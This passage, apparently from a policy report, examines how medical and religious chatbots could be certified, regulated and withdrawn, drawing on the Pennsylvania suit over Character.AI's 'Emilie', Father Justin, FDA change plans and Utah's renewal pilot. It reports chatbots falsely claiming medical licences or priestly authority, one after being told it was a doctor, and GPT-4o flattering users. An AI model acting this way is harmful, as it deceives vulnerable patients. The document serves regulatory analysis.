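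An investigator for the state opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and, from many results, chose a chatbot called "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April. He told it that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked if it could judge whether medication might help, it answered that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

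She described a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration with the British regulator. The investigator asked whether she was also licensed in Pennsylvania. She said yes, mentioned a stint in Philadelphia and gave a licence number, PS306189, that is not valid for practising medicine in the state.

The complaint has one claim, under the state's Medical Practice Act. The Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, to purport to practise it, or to "hold forth" as authorised to do so, by using a title or otherwise. The board doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, or even that Emilie's advice was bad. This makes the case much simpler than Nippon's suit against OpenAI, where the court has to decide whether drafting and analysis amount to legal practice. The complaint seeks an order to stop the conduct, but no money. Governor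 Josh Shapiro's administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

The company's best defence is probably that Emilie is fiction. An actor who plays a psychiatrist on television and reads out a licence number isn't breaking the law, and Character.AI displays prominent warnings that everything its characters say is made up. According to the complaint, the investigator created a character of his own to talk to the others, so the company could argue that both sides were role-playing. The Supreme Court has also protected some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, although the justices treated laws against impersonating officials differently.

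The state can reply that television audiences don't describe their own symptoms to the actor. The description cast the user as a patient, and a depressed person who accepted that role would be bringing a real illness into the story. That user could reasonably ask Emilie about her licence to find out whether the fiction had stopped, and her answer didn't help. I expect a court would care how many users took the claim seriously, but the complaint contains no evidence on that.

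*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by the news organisation Spotlight PA. On five sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, a character gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when a reporter asked for one. Talkie's "Dr. Jenna", who had more than 1,300 followers, gave hers as 12345. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

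Replika's character at first answered properly, saying it couldn't give advice and suggesting a healthcare provider. After the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, it gave a licence number when asked. A certifier who had asked only the first question would have passed the character.

### A credential that the speaker supplies

Kindroid told White that a character set up as a physician produces a plausible number "the same way it would invent a fictional case citation", and that its model cannot consult the state's register. This is a fair description of the problem. The model writes whatever is likely to come next in a conversation with a doctor, and when a patient asks for a licence number, that is usually a number.

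Bayes' rule shows why a chatbot's claim to be licensed is worthless as evidence. Suppose 98% of real doctors would give a licence number when asked, and 1% of unlicensed people would invent one, since that is a crime and a patient can check. A licensed doctor is then 98 times as likely to give a number as an unlicensed person. A chatbot playing a doctor gives a number almost every time, whether or not a licence exists, so the ratio is close to 1 and the patient learns almost nothing. The human's claim is informative because the threat of punishment deters most unlicensed people from lying, but that threat doesn't deter the chatbot.

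Checking the licence number solves only part of the problem. Patients who looked up PS306189 would not have found a doctor called Emilie. But registers are public, so a chatbot could give a real psychiatrist's number, and the patient would find a valid licence belonging to somebody else. A chatbot could also claim a certificate issued to a different product, or link to a fake register. Patients therefore need to find the register themselves, not through the chatbot's link, and the entry has to identify the person or product they are talking to.

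The same reasoning applies when a chatbot is honest. If a certified renewal chatbot tells a patient that the state has approved it, the statement is true but isn't evidence of approval, because an uncertified chatbot could write the same sentence.

### Laws on false claims

Most American laws on holding out were written with people in mind, but states have begun to extend them to AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's rules on medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. A system's advertising and functions may not imply that a licensed human is providing its care or advice. Emilie would very probably break this rule, but a chatbot that wrote a schedule for coming off an epilepsy drug without mentioning a licence would not.

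New York's bill S7263 is broader than a rule that covers only titles. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for answers that would be a crime if a person gave them, which includes unlicensed practice as well as the false use of a title. Applying it would therefore require deciding which answers count as practice, a difficulty that a pure title rule avoids. Operators could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

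Pennsylvania sued under existing law because it had no statute on chatbots. At least five states had one by May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). The Pennsylvania Senate passed a bill in March that would make chatbots frequently remind users that they are not talking to a person, but by June the House had not voted on it. These reminders would help only users who also know that Pennsylvania doesn't license machines. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Character.AI suit as part of a wider movement that includes the FDA and a growing number of state laws on AI in healthcare.

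### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is the opposite of a certificate, since it tells readers what not to rely on. Researchers led by Sonali Sharma at Stanford put 500 health questions to chatbots released between 2022 and 2025, MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025. In 2022, about 26% of the answers included a warning that the model was not a doctor or could not give medical advice. By 2025, fewer than 1% did. Warnings on the models' readings of medical images, such as X-rays, fell from nearly 20% to about 1%. The rates may differ for models released since then.

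Companies had some reason to drop disclaimers. A disclaimer attached to every answer can't help a patient distinguish a safe answer from a dangerous one, and people learn to skip it. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White that she isn't convinced disclaimers get through to users. Several of the companion sites put their warnings in their terms of service, which is worse because hardly anyone reads those.

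Disclaimers on only some answers could be worse than none, if the implied truth effect carries over to chatbots. A patient who sees "please check this with a doctor" under one reply about lisinopril may conclude that the next reply, without one, needs no checking. Nobody seems to have tested this, though the experiment would be cheap. A more useful warning would name the missing fact, for instance "I don't know whether you are pregnant, and this drug can harm a fetus." This tells the patient what to do next, and it won't appear under every answer.

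### Father Justin and Magisterium AI

The Catholic Church has had a case similar to Emilie's. On 23 April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared as a bearded man in clerical dress with the basilica of Assisi behind him. The organisation's IT director said he was confident that users would not mistake it for a human being. *AI 'priest' sparks more backlash than belief* (Christian, 2024) describes what happened next.

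Katie Conrad, an English professor at the University of Kansas, got Father Justin to claim that a living bishop had ordained it, and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and marry her. When OSV News, a Catholic news agency, asked whether it could forgive sins, it replied that as a priest it had that authority. But when asked whether it could hear a confession, it correctly said that the sacrament requires a personal encounter and recommended finding a priest. Its answers about its own authority depended on how the question was worded.

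Under canon law, a person who is not a priest incurs a penalty for attempting to absolve sins, an offence treated as seriously as a medical board treats a false licence. By the evening of 24 April, a day after the launch, Catholic Answers had replaced the character's clerical clothes with an ordinary shirt and renamed it Justin, without a bishop having to intervene. The organisation's president declined to say that the character had been laicised because, he said, it had never been a real priest.

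Replacing Justin's clerical collar with an ordinary shirt was a significant improvement, because people recognise a collar as a credential at a glance and it affects how they take everything else the wearer says. Without it, the organisation could still offer the same explanations of doctrine, as an educated layman might. Justin's answers would still need testing, though, because the collar alone had not caused the model to invent an ordination, just as Emilie's job description had not supplied her licence number.

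The name Magisterium AI is a subtler claim to authority. The magisterium is the Catholic Church's teaching authority, so the name alone may suggest approval. Longbeard, a technology company, launched the system in July 2023 to answer questions using a database of Church documents. Ang (2025), in *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education*, reports that the database grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025, by which time the system had processed about two million prompts. Brasch, in *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*, reports that the company claims up to 100,000 users a month.

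Ang, who teaches at a pontifical university in Rome and had access to Longbeard's internal documents, put three difficult questions to the system, including how to reconcile Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God with earlier teaching. Ang found the answers nuanced on the whole but sometimes based on too few sources. Three questions can expose a weakness, but they are little evidence of how the system handles the other two million.

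The canons don't support treating an answer as authoritative because its source documents are, though users might do so. A bishop's approval of a text doesn't extend even to a translation of it, and an answer that combines four encyclicals into two paragraphs is further from its sources than a translation is. A bishop who wanted to approve Magisterium AI could vouch for the list of documents, which a censor can read, or for passages that the system quotes word for word. If he approved the whole system, he would be vouching for answers that it has not yet generated.

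### A usable mark

A mark for AI can name its issuer and date, as an imprimatur does, and have an entry in a public register, as a licence does. It also has to identify the deployment as well as the product. And it has to state its scope in words a patient will understand, which neither of the older marks does. The register entry for a chatbot that renews prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs might look like this, with invented details.

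| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | State medical board, with a phone number | Nobody can confirm the approval, as with "with ecclesiastical approval" |
| Deployment | Renewal service on one clinic's website, model version 4.1, with its instructions and drug database | A company shows the certificate on a different or later product |
| Scope | May renew these 12 drugs for adults who already take them. May not advise on stopping or changing a drug | Patients assume that the approval covers everything it writes |
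| Date | Examined in March 2027, valid for that version | Patients rely on a check of something that no longer exists |
| Register | Entry 0417 on the board's own site | The chatbot can invent the mark |

The software around the conversation should display the mark in a part of the screen where the model can't write. A phone's operating system or an app store could do this better than the company's own app, much as the browser displayed the padlock. Touching the mark should open the board's register, not a page the company controls. A link to the register entry would also help pharmacists. In Utah they can already see that an AI system issued a renewal, and the link would show them whether the drug was on the system's list.

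Scope is the hardest part of a certification to show. A patient might open the service to renew lisinopril, see the board's mark, and then ask whether to stop taking the drug. The mark stays on the screen while the chatbot answers a question it isn't approved to answer. A second program could hide the mark whenever the conversation leaves the approved scope, but it would sometimes fail to detect the change.

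Marking individual pieces of text is safer where possible. The renewal can carry the mark, and so can a passage that the chatbot quotes word for word from an approved collection, since ordinary software can confirm that the words match. Everything else would carry a plain notice that nobody has checked it. This follows the result from the third group in the headline experiment, who saw both kinds of stamp and stopped taking a missing stamp as approval.

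The certifier should also test what the chatbot claims about itself. Software can ask it thousands of times, in different wordings, whether it is a doctor and what its licence number is. Some of the prompts should first tell it that it is a doctor, as the Spotlight PA reporter told Replika. If it makes no false claim in 3,000 attempts, its rate of false claims on similar prompts is probably below one in 1,000.

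The mark itself needs testing before anyone relies on it, and the padlock shows what can happen without a test. Volunteers would use the chatbot with the mark on screen, then say who approved the chatbot, what it was approved for, and whether they would rely on it to decide whether to stop taking their tablets. If a third say they would rely on it, the board should change the mark's design, however accurate the register is.

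## Renewing and withdrawing permission

Every entry in a certifier's register goes out of date. The company updates its chatbot, a drug's label changes, or a doctor finds a fault that the examiners missed. The certifier then has to decide whether the approval still covers the system, and sometimes has to withdraw its approval.

### Renewal

Canon 829 of the Vatican's Code of Canon Law requires fresh approval for each new edition or translation, but not for a reprint, as the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith explained in its 1992 instruction. A publisher can print more copies of an approved catechism without asking again, but needs new approval to rewrite a chapter. For an AI system, running the same model version on more computers would be a reprint, and a retrained version would be a new edition even if the product name stayed the same.

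The canon sets no expiry date for permission, but a 1971 Vatican directory called for limited trials of a catechism before its final publication and a review "after a certain period of time", without saying how long (cited in Boyle, Ivory and colleagues, *The Approval of Catechisms and Catechetical Materials*, 1986).

Medical licences expire after one to three years in most US states. California renewed 73,605 doctors' licences in the year to June 2025, according to the Medical Board of California's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Doctors there renew every two years by paying a fee and declaring that they have completed 50 hours of continuing education. They take no examination, so renewal mainly confirms that nobody has disciplined them.

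Specialty boards also test doctors they have already certified. The American Board of Internal Medicine, for example, lets them answer 30 questions online every quarter for five years instead of sitting one long examination. It is unclear whether such tests help patients. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2014) compared internists who first certified in 1991, and had to recertify, with those who certified in 1989 and held their certificates for life. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care can prevent followed similar trends among the two groups' patients, but costs grew slightly less for patients of the doctors who had to recertify.

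Renewal serves a different purpose for AI than for doctors. A doctor may forget things or pick up bad habits over ten years, but a fixed model version will do about as well on the same written test next year as it did this year. Its medical knowledge can still become outdated as regulators approve new drugs and journals retract old findings. An annual test, such as the one Bressman's group proposes, should therefore concentrate on what has changed in medicine since the version was trained. Because a company can replace the version at any time between renewals, the certifier needs a rule for updates more than a fixed renewal schedule.

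### Approving changes in advance

The FDA normally requires a manufacturer to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on the oversight of medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock AI devices once the agency has authorised them. The software then stays the same even when more data could improve it.

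Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a range of future changes along with the device. The agency calls this a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts:

- a description of each planned change
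- the method for making and testing it, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

If a change is in the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The FDA wants plans to contain only a few specific changes, all testable and within the device's existing purpose. Retraining on more patients or supporting a new make of scanner may qualify. A significant change that isn't in the plan, or that fails its tests, will probably need a new application. The FDA also wants manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that updates may change how the device performs.

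Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already used a plan of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated software had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and do no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had a predetermined change control plan. The researchers could not identify why. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and developers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this problem with similar European plans. The EU's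 AI Act also exempts changes defined in advance from a fresh assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

Neither rule alone suits a chatbot that changes often. Suppose an examination takes two months and the company releases a new version every six weeks. If canon 829 applied to every change, the approved version would always be out of date, and patients would wait two months for a known fault to be fixed. But the developer of a general model can't describe its next version the way Fibresolve's makers could describe theirs. Retraining changes the model's answers on thousands of subjects at once, and testing is the main way the developer finds out which answers changed.

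A certifier could use both rules, for different parts of a deployment. A plan would cover changes around the model, such as updated drug labels or new wording on the screen. A new model version would count as a new edition and repeat the large written test, with a new trial on volunteers if its conversations had changed noticeably. The company could add a new refusal immediately and have it tested afterwards, since waiting would leave patients exposed to the fault it was meant to fix. The certificate should require the company to use a fixed version. Developers eventually retire old versions, so a clinic has to arrange the next examination before its version is retired.

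The written test should compare versions case by case as well as by total score. Suppose the old version handles 2,850 of 3,000 cases correctly and the new one 2,880. The new version may have fixed 90 errors and made 60 new ones. A doctor should read those 60 before approving the update, since they could all concern pregnant patients.

The certifier should also keep comparing new versions with the one it first examined. If a rule lets each update score one percentage point below the last, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without breaking it. The FDA guards against a similar problem with medical devices. A manufacturer who seeks clearance by showing that a new device resembles an existing one must compare it with the version of the existing device that the agency reviewed, not one changed later under a plan the agency approved in advance.

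### Galileo, Wilhelm and Küng

Galileo's *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* came out in Florence in February 1632 with permissions from church officials printed at the front. Niccolò Riccardi, the chief censor in Rome, had asked for changes and then left the final check to the inquisitor in Florence, partly because plague had disrupted travel. That summer Pope Urban VIII ordered sales to stop. In June 1633 the Inquisition banned the book and sentenced Galileo to imprisonment, which he served mostly under house arrest.

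Galileo's judges gave him no credit for having permission to publish because he had not told Riccardi about an order of 1616 against defending the view that the earth moves. Historians still argue about what that order said. The judges' objection was sound in principle, whatever one thinks of the verdict, and the same principle would suit AI. If a company hides a known fault when it applies for a certificate, the certifier should be able to withdraw it without proving that the fault has hurt anyone.

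The ban came too late to stop the book from spreading. Most of the roughly one thousand copies had already reached readers, and a Latin translation appeared in Strasbourg in 1635. The *Dialogue* stayed on the Church's list of forbidden books until 1835.

Anthony Wilhelm's *Christ Among Us*, a guide to the Catholic faith for adults, had sold more than a million copies with an imprimatur from the archdiocese of Newark when Rome told Archbishop Peter Gerety to withdraw the imprimatur in 1984. Gerety explained the decision in a letter that Boyle and colleagues quote. Rome objected that the book cited individual theologians as though their opinions could replace Church teaching, and did not consider it "revisable" because this method ran through the whole text. Wilhelm's Catholic publisher dropped the book, but Harper & Row, a commercial firm, took it over and kept selling it.

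Hans Küng, a Swiss priest, held a chair in the Catholic theology faculty at the University of Tübingen in Germany, where professors need the local bishop's approval to teach. In 1970 he published a book questioning whether popes are infallible. The Vatican's Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith opened a case in 1971, warned him in 1975, and declared in December 1979 that he could no longer be considered a Catholic theologian. The bishop then withdrew his approval. In response, the university moved Küng's chair and institute out of the Catholic faculty, and he taught at the university until he retired in 1996.

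By the 1980s the Church could withdraw only its own endorsement. That mattered in parishes and seminaries, which the Church controls, but Wilhelm kept his readers and Küng kept his students. Similarly, if an AI company lost a voluntary certificate, hospitals that require it would drop the company's chatbot, but everyone else could keep using it.

### How often boards and journals act

Medical boards have more power, because a doctor who treats patients without a licence commits an offence, but they seldom use it. Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* counts 1,289 serious actions in 2021, 1,250 in 2022 and 1,196 in 2023. It includes only actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revoking or suspending a licence, and reports an average of 0.81 a year for every 1,000 licence holders. If every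 doctor ran that risk every year, about 3% would face one during a 35-year career.

The rates varied widely between states. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Oshel and Steinbrook blame the boards for the difference, because they see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors behave eleven times worse. Pennsylvania's medical board, which later sued over the chatbot "Emilie", reported 30 serious actions in 2021, 13 in 2022 and none in 2023. Late reports may explain part of that fall, since the data date from March 2024.

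Boards depend heavily on complaints. In the year to June 2025 the Medical Board of California received 9,707 complaints about doctors and referred 1,012 for investigation. It also passed 445 investigations to the state's attorney general, whose lawyers prosecute disciplinary cases. Many of the complaints it closed early lacked evidence or fell outside its powers. A patient can complain only about something she has noticed, and she may never learn that a renewal was a mistake. With an AI system's records, an inspector who knows of a fault can use software to search every past conversation for it.

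Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, a record, and more than 8,000 of them came from one publisher, Hindawi. That was still only about one retraction for every 500 papers published that year. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) studied 2,047 retractions in biomedicine and the life sciences and found that journals took almost 33 months on average to retract a paper after publishing it.

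Researchers often go on citing a paper after it has been retracted. In 2005 the journal *Chest* published a small trial reporting that omega-3 supplements reduced inflammation in patients with chronic lung disease. The journal retracted it in 2008 because the data were false. Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) examined 112 later papers that cited the trial, some from as late as 2019. Of these, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those 107 described the trial in detail. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) looked at 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited retracted work after its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction.

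*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (Thelwall, 2025) notes that new citations to a paper usually fall after it is retracted, although most of those that remain are positive. Journals generally leave a retracted paper online with a notice, but they cannot add the notice to copies that researchers have already downloaded. Authors also copy references from one another without opening the original.

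### Chatbots and retracted research

Language models learn from all these copies. Thelwall's group gave ChatGPT the titles and abstracts of 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns, and asked it to rate each paper's quality 30 times. They didn't ask about retractions, because ordinary users wouldn't. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a concern, and most of the ratings were high, according to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*. In another test from 2025, recorded in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers cited retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

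Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted doesn't help much if the model can't look anything up. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three offline models about 161 of the most widely discussed retracted papers, all retracted well before the models' training ended. The models still answered that 82% to 88% of the papers had not been retracted, often on the grounds that the title and abstract didn't mention it. All three were wrong about 125 papers, compared with about 98 expected if their errors had been independent, so a second model is a poor check on the first.

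These models rarely described a sound paper as retracted, but their false claims could be very convincing. One produced a full but fictitious notice from a journal's editor, with references to the papers that the author had supposedly plagiarised. Other chatbots mislabelled sound papers more often. Researchers tested 21 of them on papers by Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist with more than 200 retractions, and by other authors. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They also wrongly listed almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of the other authors' valid papers, apparently because they judged papers partly by the author's reputation.

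Tools marketed to researchers did worse than general chatbots in one comparison. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. Consensus was also the least consistent. When the researchers repeated a question, the rating of its answer changed about a quarter of the time.

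The newest chatbots search the web more readily and should do better than earlier ones, but a certifier doesn't have to rely on that. The main database of retractions has been free to use since 2023, so software can look up every paper a chatbot cites before the patient sees the answer. It is harder to catch a chatbot that repeats a false finding without citing anything, for instance by recommending omega-3 capsules for lung disease. An examiner could collect claims that rest mainly on a retracted paper and ask the chatbot about each one.

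### Switching off a hosted model

A company can correct every copy of a faulty model at once only if the model runs on computers that the company controls, as the most popular chatbots do. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April, and the next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. No medical board could correct the advice of a whole profession in a day. OpenAI later said that its tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, and that it had no specific test for flattery.

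On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the government's new role in model releases as licensing in practice, although a June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A doctor who may lose their licence normally receives written charges and a hearing. A certifier with power over a model used by millions of people should have to give its reasons at least as clearly.

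The same switch cuts off every user whom the system was serving well. Consider again the invented renewal chatbot that handles 100,000 requests a year and wrongly renews lisinopril for one patient in 2,000, someone whose lips and tongue once swelled on the drug. Switching the chatbot off for a month would prevent about four dangerous renewals. It would also send about 8,300 patients elsewhere, and if 5% of them failed to get their pills, 415 people would go without. Let e be the rate of dangerous errors, H the harm of one error, g the share of users who would go without treatment, and D the harm to each of them. The shutdown does more good than harm if

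e × H > g × D

In this example g ÷ e is 100, so a dangerous renewal has to be at least 100 times as harmful as a month without pills. It may well be, since the swelling can block a patient's airway, but a regulator would have to judge this with poor information while patients complained. The regulator would be tempted to wait for more evidence, and meanwhile the fault would remain in every copy.

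Users also object when a company withdraws a model they like. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days after many users protested. Some had become attached to the model's manner. A certifier that withdraws permission from a popular system should expect similar pressure, though popularity is a bad reason to keep an unsafe system.

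A system is much easier to shut down if something can replace it. OpenAI could act quickly in April because it still had the previous version. A certifier could require every company to keep its last approved version ready to run, which would help whenever an update introduced a fault. If the last approved version has the fault too, patients will need human doctors. Without Doctronic's chatbot, doctors in Utah would have had to handle more than three times as many requests as the chatbot referred to them, so the company should have to show that it could arrange for enough doctors to do so.

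### Copies and answers already in use

Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The three models in Thelwall's offline test, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, are open-weight. Developers cannot disable copies that people have already downloaded. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had generated false criminal allegations about her. The removal did not affect copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain an open-weight model and rename it, so a public warning about the original may never reach people who use the altered copy.

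A certifier can control organisations that use a downloadable model. A clinic's certificate could require its software to check the board's register every morning and stop if the entry was gone. To confirm which version the clinic was running, an inspector could compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. These checks work for a clinic that wants to keep its certificate, but they have no effect on a patient who runs a downloaded model at home. No certifier can recall that copy, just as Rome could not recall the copies of Galileo's *Dialogue* in Strasbourg.

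Withdrawing a system also leaves its past answers in use. If the hypothetical chatbot renewed lisinopril for 90 days at a time, about a dozen of the 50 patients it endangered in a year would still have the drug at home on the day the board switched it off. The company would have to find them in its records and telephone them, which a journal can't do for a retracted paper because it has no list of readers. This would be harder for the company behind a general chatbot. It could message its account holders, but it would have to search private health conversations to find the right ones, and it couldn't reach people who had used the chatbot without an account or heard its advice from a relative.

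### Measures short of a shutdown

A certifier who can only approve or revoke will probably revoke too rarely. Smaller measures make it easier to act early:

| Measure | With people | With an AI system | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | A hospital stops a surgeon from doing one operation | The board takes lisinopril off the list of drugs the chatbot may renew | The fault is confined to one drug or subject |
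| Probation | A doctor practises under conditions | A doctor approves every answer before release | The cause is unclear |
| Local suspension | One hospital withdraws a doctor's privileges | One clinic switches off its deployment | The fault lies in the clinic's own data or instructions |
| Earlier version | None | The company restores the last approved version | The fault came with an update |
| Full withdrawal | The board revokes the licence | The company stops the system everywhere | The fault runs through everything, or the company concealed it |

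Narrowing a suspension can make it much easier to justify. If lisinopril and its close relatives make up a tenth of the chatbot's renewals, suspending only those drugs would prevent the same four dangerous renewals a month and affect 830 patients instead of 8,300. A dangerous renewal would then need to be only ten times as harmful as a month without pills to justify the suspension. Narrowing probably won't work when the fault is present throughout. Rome objected to the method of *Christ Among Us*, which ran through the entire book, so an editor couldn't have fixed it by correcting a chapter. Similarly, a board can take one drug off a list, but GPT-4o's flattery could turn up in any conversation, so OpenAI had to replace that version.

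Probation may work better for AI than for doctors. Oshel and Steinbrook left probation out of their count of serious actions because boards can't enforce most of its conditions, such as having a chaperone in the room during certain examinations. With software, the company can block every prescription renewal until a doctor signs it, and its records will show whether it did so. This is manageable for a system of modest size, since 100,000 renewals a year at three minutes each would keep about three doctors busy. Reviewing every message from a general chatbot that handles billions a day would be impossible.

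Local suspension fits the way hospitals already work. Under Bressman's proposal, as Penn LDI outlines it, a hospital committee could deactivate a licensed model that missed the hospital's targets, without waiting for a board. That would be enough for a fault in one hospital's drug database. But if the fault is in the model version, every other hospital using that version has it too, and the first hospital should have to report what it found. American hospitals must already consult the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments, when they appoint a doctor and at least every two years afterwards. The public can't look up individual doctors in it. Bressman's group wants a public list of disciplined models and the repairs required of their makers, which is better for a product that patients use without a hospital.

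The certifier should decide before approval what will trigger each measure, because it will be under pressure once patients depend on the system. Suppose doctors check 830 renewals a month and the board tolerates one serious error in 1,000. The board could announce that four or more serious errors in a month will put the system on probation. At the tolerated rate, this would happen by chance in only about 1% of months. If the true rate rose to five in 1,000, the probability of triggering probation would be about 60% in any given month and about 84% within two months. If reviewers miss half of the serious errors, triggering probation will take much longer.

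After a company repairs a fault, the certifier should rerun the large written test before restoring full permission. The test should now include the case that caused the suspension and many variations on it, because a developer can easily teach a chatbot to ask about swollen lips without teaching it to notice when a patient says her face "puffed up a bit" last year.

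## Choosing who certifies and who answers for errors

Writing secret test questions, keeping a register and deciding when to suspend a chatbot all take expertise. For medical AI, most of that expertise belongs to doctors, who could lose work to chatbots, and to AI companies, which want to sell them. The designers of a scheme must choose between these groups or combine them, then decide who pays and who loses a licence when a certified system makes a mistake.

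### Friedman and Arrow

The economist Milton Friedman made the standard case against professional licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He pointed out that customers who have been cheated rarely ask legislators to license an occupation, while people who already work in it often do. Those people then sit on the licensing board, limit the number of newcomers and charge more. Friedman thought certification would inform patients just as well without stopping them from choosing a cheaper, uncertified practitioner.

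Kenneth Arrow, another economist, gave the usual reply a year later in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. Patients can't try a treatment before they buy it, and most are seriously ill too rarely to learn from experience. The doctor knows far more than they do, and both sides know it, so patients need a guarantee from somebody else. Arrow agreed that limits on entry benefit existing doctors, but he doubted the public would have supported the limits for that reason alone.

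Both were partly right, since licensing midwives saved lives while licensing many ordinary occupations seems to cost more than it is worth. Friedman's suspicion fits some boards well. North Carolina's dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The same rule would presumably apply to a board run by people from AI companies.

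A rough way to tell a safety rule from a protectionist one is to ask whether its supporters would apply it to human practitioners too.

### Utah's medical board and the AI office

Utah's medical board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, had no part in the decision to let Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions. The state signed the agreement in October 2025 and the service opened in January 2026. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. Speaking for himself, he summed up the state's attitude as "And no, you don't have a say in it." None of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor, according to ABC News, which carried the report.

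On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, eight doctors and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who renew without one can stay on an outdated drug for years. They also wrote that financial motives had overridden the duty to have clinicians review such proposals.

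The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who directs the licensing division, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, signed the Utah Department of Commerce reply. They pointed out that a doctor reviewed every renewal, and wrote that the state had no financial interest in any company and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They reminded the board that its role is advisory, and added in a footnote that such letters should come only from public meetings. They also invited members to review the pilot's data, comment on future proposals and suggest specialists who could help.

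The officials had the better argument about the immediate danger, since no renewal reached a pharmacy without a doctor's approval. The board had the better argument about procedure, since the state had more than two months between signing and launch to consult it, and consulted only medical professionals its own office had found. In its letter, the board also asked more of the chatbot than Utah asks of people, since doctors who cover for colleagues often approve refills with little review. Friedman would have looked for that kind of double standard, though it doesn't prove that the members were protecting their incomes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy isn't neutral either, because its three objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

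Relations improved in June. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a discussion on 18 June with Boyd, outside academics and the Federation of State Medical Boards. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether to. Jonathan Olsen, a doctor on the board, suggested a working group, and an administrator asked for the names of members who wanted to work with the AI office. The State of Utah published slides proposing that the group review each AI system's scope and the evidence on its competence and supervision.

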